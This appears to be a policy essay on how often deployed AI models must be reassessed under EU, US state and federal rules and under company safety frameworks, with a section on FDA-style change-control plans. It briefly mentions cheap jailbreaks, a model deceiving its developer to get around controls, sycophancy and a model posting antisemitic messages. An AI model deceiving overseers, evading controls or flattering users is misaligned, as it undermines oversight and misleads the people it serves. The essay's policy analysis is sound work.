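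The provider of a high-risk system must assess it against the EU AI Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it, a duty called post-market monitoring. It must generally report a serious incident within 15 days, but a death within ten and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. If an outside body certifies the system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such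 as hiring.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no interval for repeating an evaluation.

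The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Under its safety chapter, a company gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions this would stop being true. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasoning. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, new uses, serious incidents, near misses, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change.

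The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. Like aviation's rule for unchanged software, the second exception fails to account for new attacks. The general duty to update still applies after a new attack, but only if the company learns of the attack and considers it serious enough.

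Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a point release usually doesn't count as a new model, because everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts is part of the same model's lifecycle. A customer who retrains a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power. This limit is a poor guide to safety, since Antonelli and colleagues jailbroke a large model with less than $2 of retraining.

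### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer decides what counts as substantially modified and explains in its framework how it makes that decision.

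These developers also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. They don't include a jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so a developer could find and fix a universal jailbreak without having to tell the state.

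New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with such laws by August 2026.

No federal law sets comparable duties. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, and it does not require further testing after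 release.

But the government has used other powers. It forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 ten days after the order. In August, ARI described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't plan their retesting around criteria they haven't seen.

### Company policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a policy on severe risks. Among the policies of the three largest developers, Anthropic's has the clearest timetable.

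Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than for each release, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new public model only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026.

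Anthropic's Risk Reports can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, readers may be relying on information seven months old. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. The system cards it publishes with new models provide some updates between reports.

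Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, for example by helping to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

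It can be hard to tell when that threshold has been reached. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the statement to investors was about the company's research and the system card's conclusion was about one model. But the duty to get an outside review depends on a model crossing the threshold, so it is unclear whether the statement to investors triggers that duty.

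Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires the company to assess every frontier model it plans to release. OpenAI must also reassess an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as allowing fine-tuning, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A minor version needs a new assessment if its capabilities have improved unexpectedly. The framework sets no fixed interval for retesting. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions need another one only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

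Earlier policies called for more frequent testing. In 2023 OpenAI planned new evaluations whenever effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, had doubled. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic also had a three-month limit. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had missed this deadline by three days, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. This is reasonable, since repeating a weak test doesn't make it stronger, but the extension also shows how easily a company can relax its own rules.

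California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under it. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a document separate from its policy on Risk Reports, so a late Risk Report would not necessarily break the law.

### How the rules compare with the pace of releases

The table shows what each rule requires once a system is in use, or before release in the case of the executive order.

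| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Fixed interval | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modification or serious incident | Certificates last at most four or five years | An approved body for some systems |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable models | Reasons to doubt that the risks are still acceptable, or a serious incident | Six months, with exceptions | Independent evaluators in most cases |
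| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified model, or a critical safety incident | One year for the framework, three months for summaries of internal risk | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California's | One year for the framework | A state office, but no compulsory audit |
| US executive order | Planned release of a model with advanced hacking abilities | None | Government testing, if the developer agrees |
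| Anthropic's policy | Significantly more capable public model, or significantly riskier internal one | Three to six months | Compulsory for some heavily redacted reports, plus a yearly check of procedures |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | New frontier model, significant change in access, or unexpected gain in capability | None | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | New frontier model, or a later version that is materially more capable | None | At Google DeepMind's discretion |

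Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out an average of 76 or 77 days after the version before them. At that pace, a six-month interval covers more than two versions, and a yearly interval covers nearly five. OpenAI has been moving its chat-latest name to a new version about four times in six months.

Outside review takes even longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR had access to a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after the date it assessed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 between those two dates and Fable 5.2 four days after the review was published.

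Releases may slow down. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause would give reviewers time to catch up, but attackers can keep working on models already public.

### Which causes of decline the rules catch

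The rules cover model updates better than other changes, but they mostly address updates that make a model more capable. An update can weaken safeguards without increasing capability. Franco's results suggest that Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak by persuasion than Fable 5, and this alone would not trigger a new analysis under Anthropic's policy or a new assessment under Google DeepMind's. The instructions that made Grok post antisemitic messages did not change the model's weights. These policies also focus on catastrophic risks, so they would probably not have required OpenAI to test GPT-4o for sycophancy.

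The European Code explicitly lists new tools as a reason for reassessment, and OpenAI's framework covers significant new features. In California, whether new tools count depends on how each developer defines a substantial modification. All these duties fall on the model's developer. A company that connects another developer's model to its own email and bank account may have no duty to test the combination, unless the result is a high-risk system under European law.

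Changes in use get less attention. Post-market monitoring under the AI Act would catch some of them, but only for high-risk systems, and the Code lists new uses among its examples. None of the American rules in the table is triggered when new kinds of users take up a model.

These rules work least well for new attacks, because new attacks don't change the model and nobody has to announce them. Under the Code, a company that learns of a serious new attack may have to update its Model Report. Anthropic's policy also commits it to continual red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards so that officials can test them. These measures could catch an attack within days, but the promise to the government is voluntary, and Anthropic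 decides which jailbreaks are significant.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Under American medical-device law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking a new approval for each one. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

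A plan has three parts:

- **The changes.** The manufacturer lists specific modifications, such as retraining an image-reading program on scans from a new type of scanner.
- **The protocol.** For each change, it explains what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, what test results it must achieve and how it will release the update.
- **The impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another and add up over time.

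The device must keep its intended use. If an update fails its tests or goes beyond the plan, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and may need a new authorisation. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in its first assessment.

For a general-purpose model, the easiest plan to write would cover a single safeguard, such as the biology classifier that Anthropic loosened in August. The plan might let Anthropic retrain the classifier at any time, as long as tests showed with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than 1% of harmful requests. In a test of 1,000 independent harmful requests, the retrained classifier could then miss at most four.

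Such a test would also reject many good updates. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass only about 44% of the time. If the test used 3,000 requests, a classifier could miss up to 20 and still pass, and one with the same 0.5% miss rate would pass about 92% of the time. The plan would also have to require fresh attacks for each test, limits on side effects such as false alarms, and a comparison with the first version as well as the previous one.

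A plan for retraining the model itself would be much harder to write. An image-reading program has one intended use, which its maker can test thoroughly. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and retraining could affect any of them. A developer might therefore get approval for a narrow set of changes, such as editing the system prompt or supporting another language, and treat switching to a new model or adding a payment tool as outside the plan.

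A change control plan also covers only what the manufacturer does. For an AI model, it would need a separate clause that suspends permission for updates, or even for continued use, if attackers learn to defeat the tested safeguards. Someone would have to approve the plan, and no American agency currently has that role for general-purpose models.

### The dispute over stricter duties

Most proposals for stricter rules would add outside checks and delays. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require large developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Developers would publish the results and answer to an agency with the power to act on them. In July, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "independent evaluation, and reporting" (*Congress moves at tech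 pace*). In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted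 a wait of only 14 days for itself and has delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

Of the five, the evaluators inside companies would do the most to keep findings up to date, because they could see a change to a model or safeguard as it happened instead of months later. The waiting period would mainly give people time to examine a model before it influenced its successor. Judging by METR's review, even 90 days might be too short for a thorough outside assessment, and 14 days certainly would be.

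Some of the criticism concerns who is proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That invites a charge of regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors.

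Strict rules can favour a market leader, since a large company can more easily afford audits and a delay may preserve its lead. Anthropic's June proposal would use revenue and spending thresholds to exempt smaller companies. This addresses the concern for start-ups, but not for a large rival trying to catch up. The concern about favouring the leader is also weaker when an independent agency has its own testers than when rules let each company decide when to test. An evaluator can judge whether a rule would catch failures without deciding why Anthropic supports it.

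Other opponents object to delay. A draft of the June executive order would have given the government 90 days with a model, but the signed version gives it 30. Some in the industry had wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies feared delays to their products and trouble sharing models with allied countries for testing. It adds that others attributed opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

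A 90-day window is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's recent versions, so the government would start on a new version before finishing the last one. The window would delay each release by 90 days but wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent, because the company could build the next model in the meantime. Amodei's speed limit would slow development more directly, because the company couldn't use its best model for that work. Urgent repairs should be exempt from both delays.

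Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that a federal law should generally leave states free to set stricter rules, and that complying with that law should not protect a company from lawsuits. On that view, a developer that met every deadline for retesting could still be liable if it carelessly relied on an outdated finding and someone was hurt.
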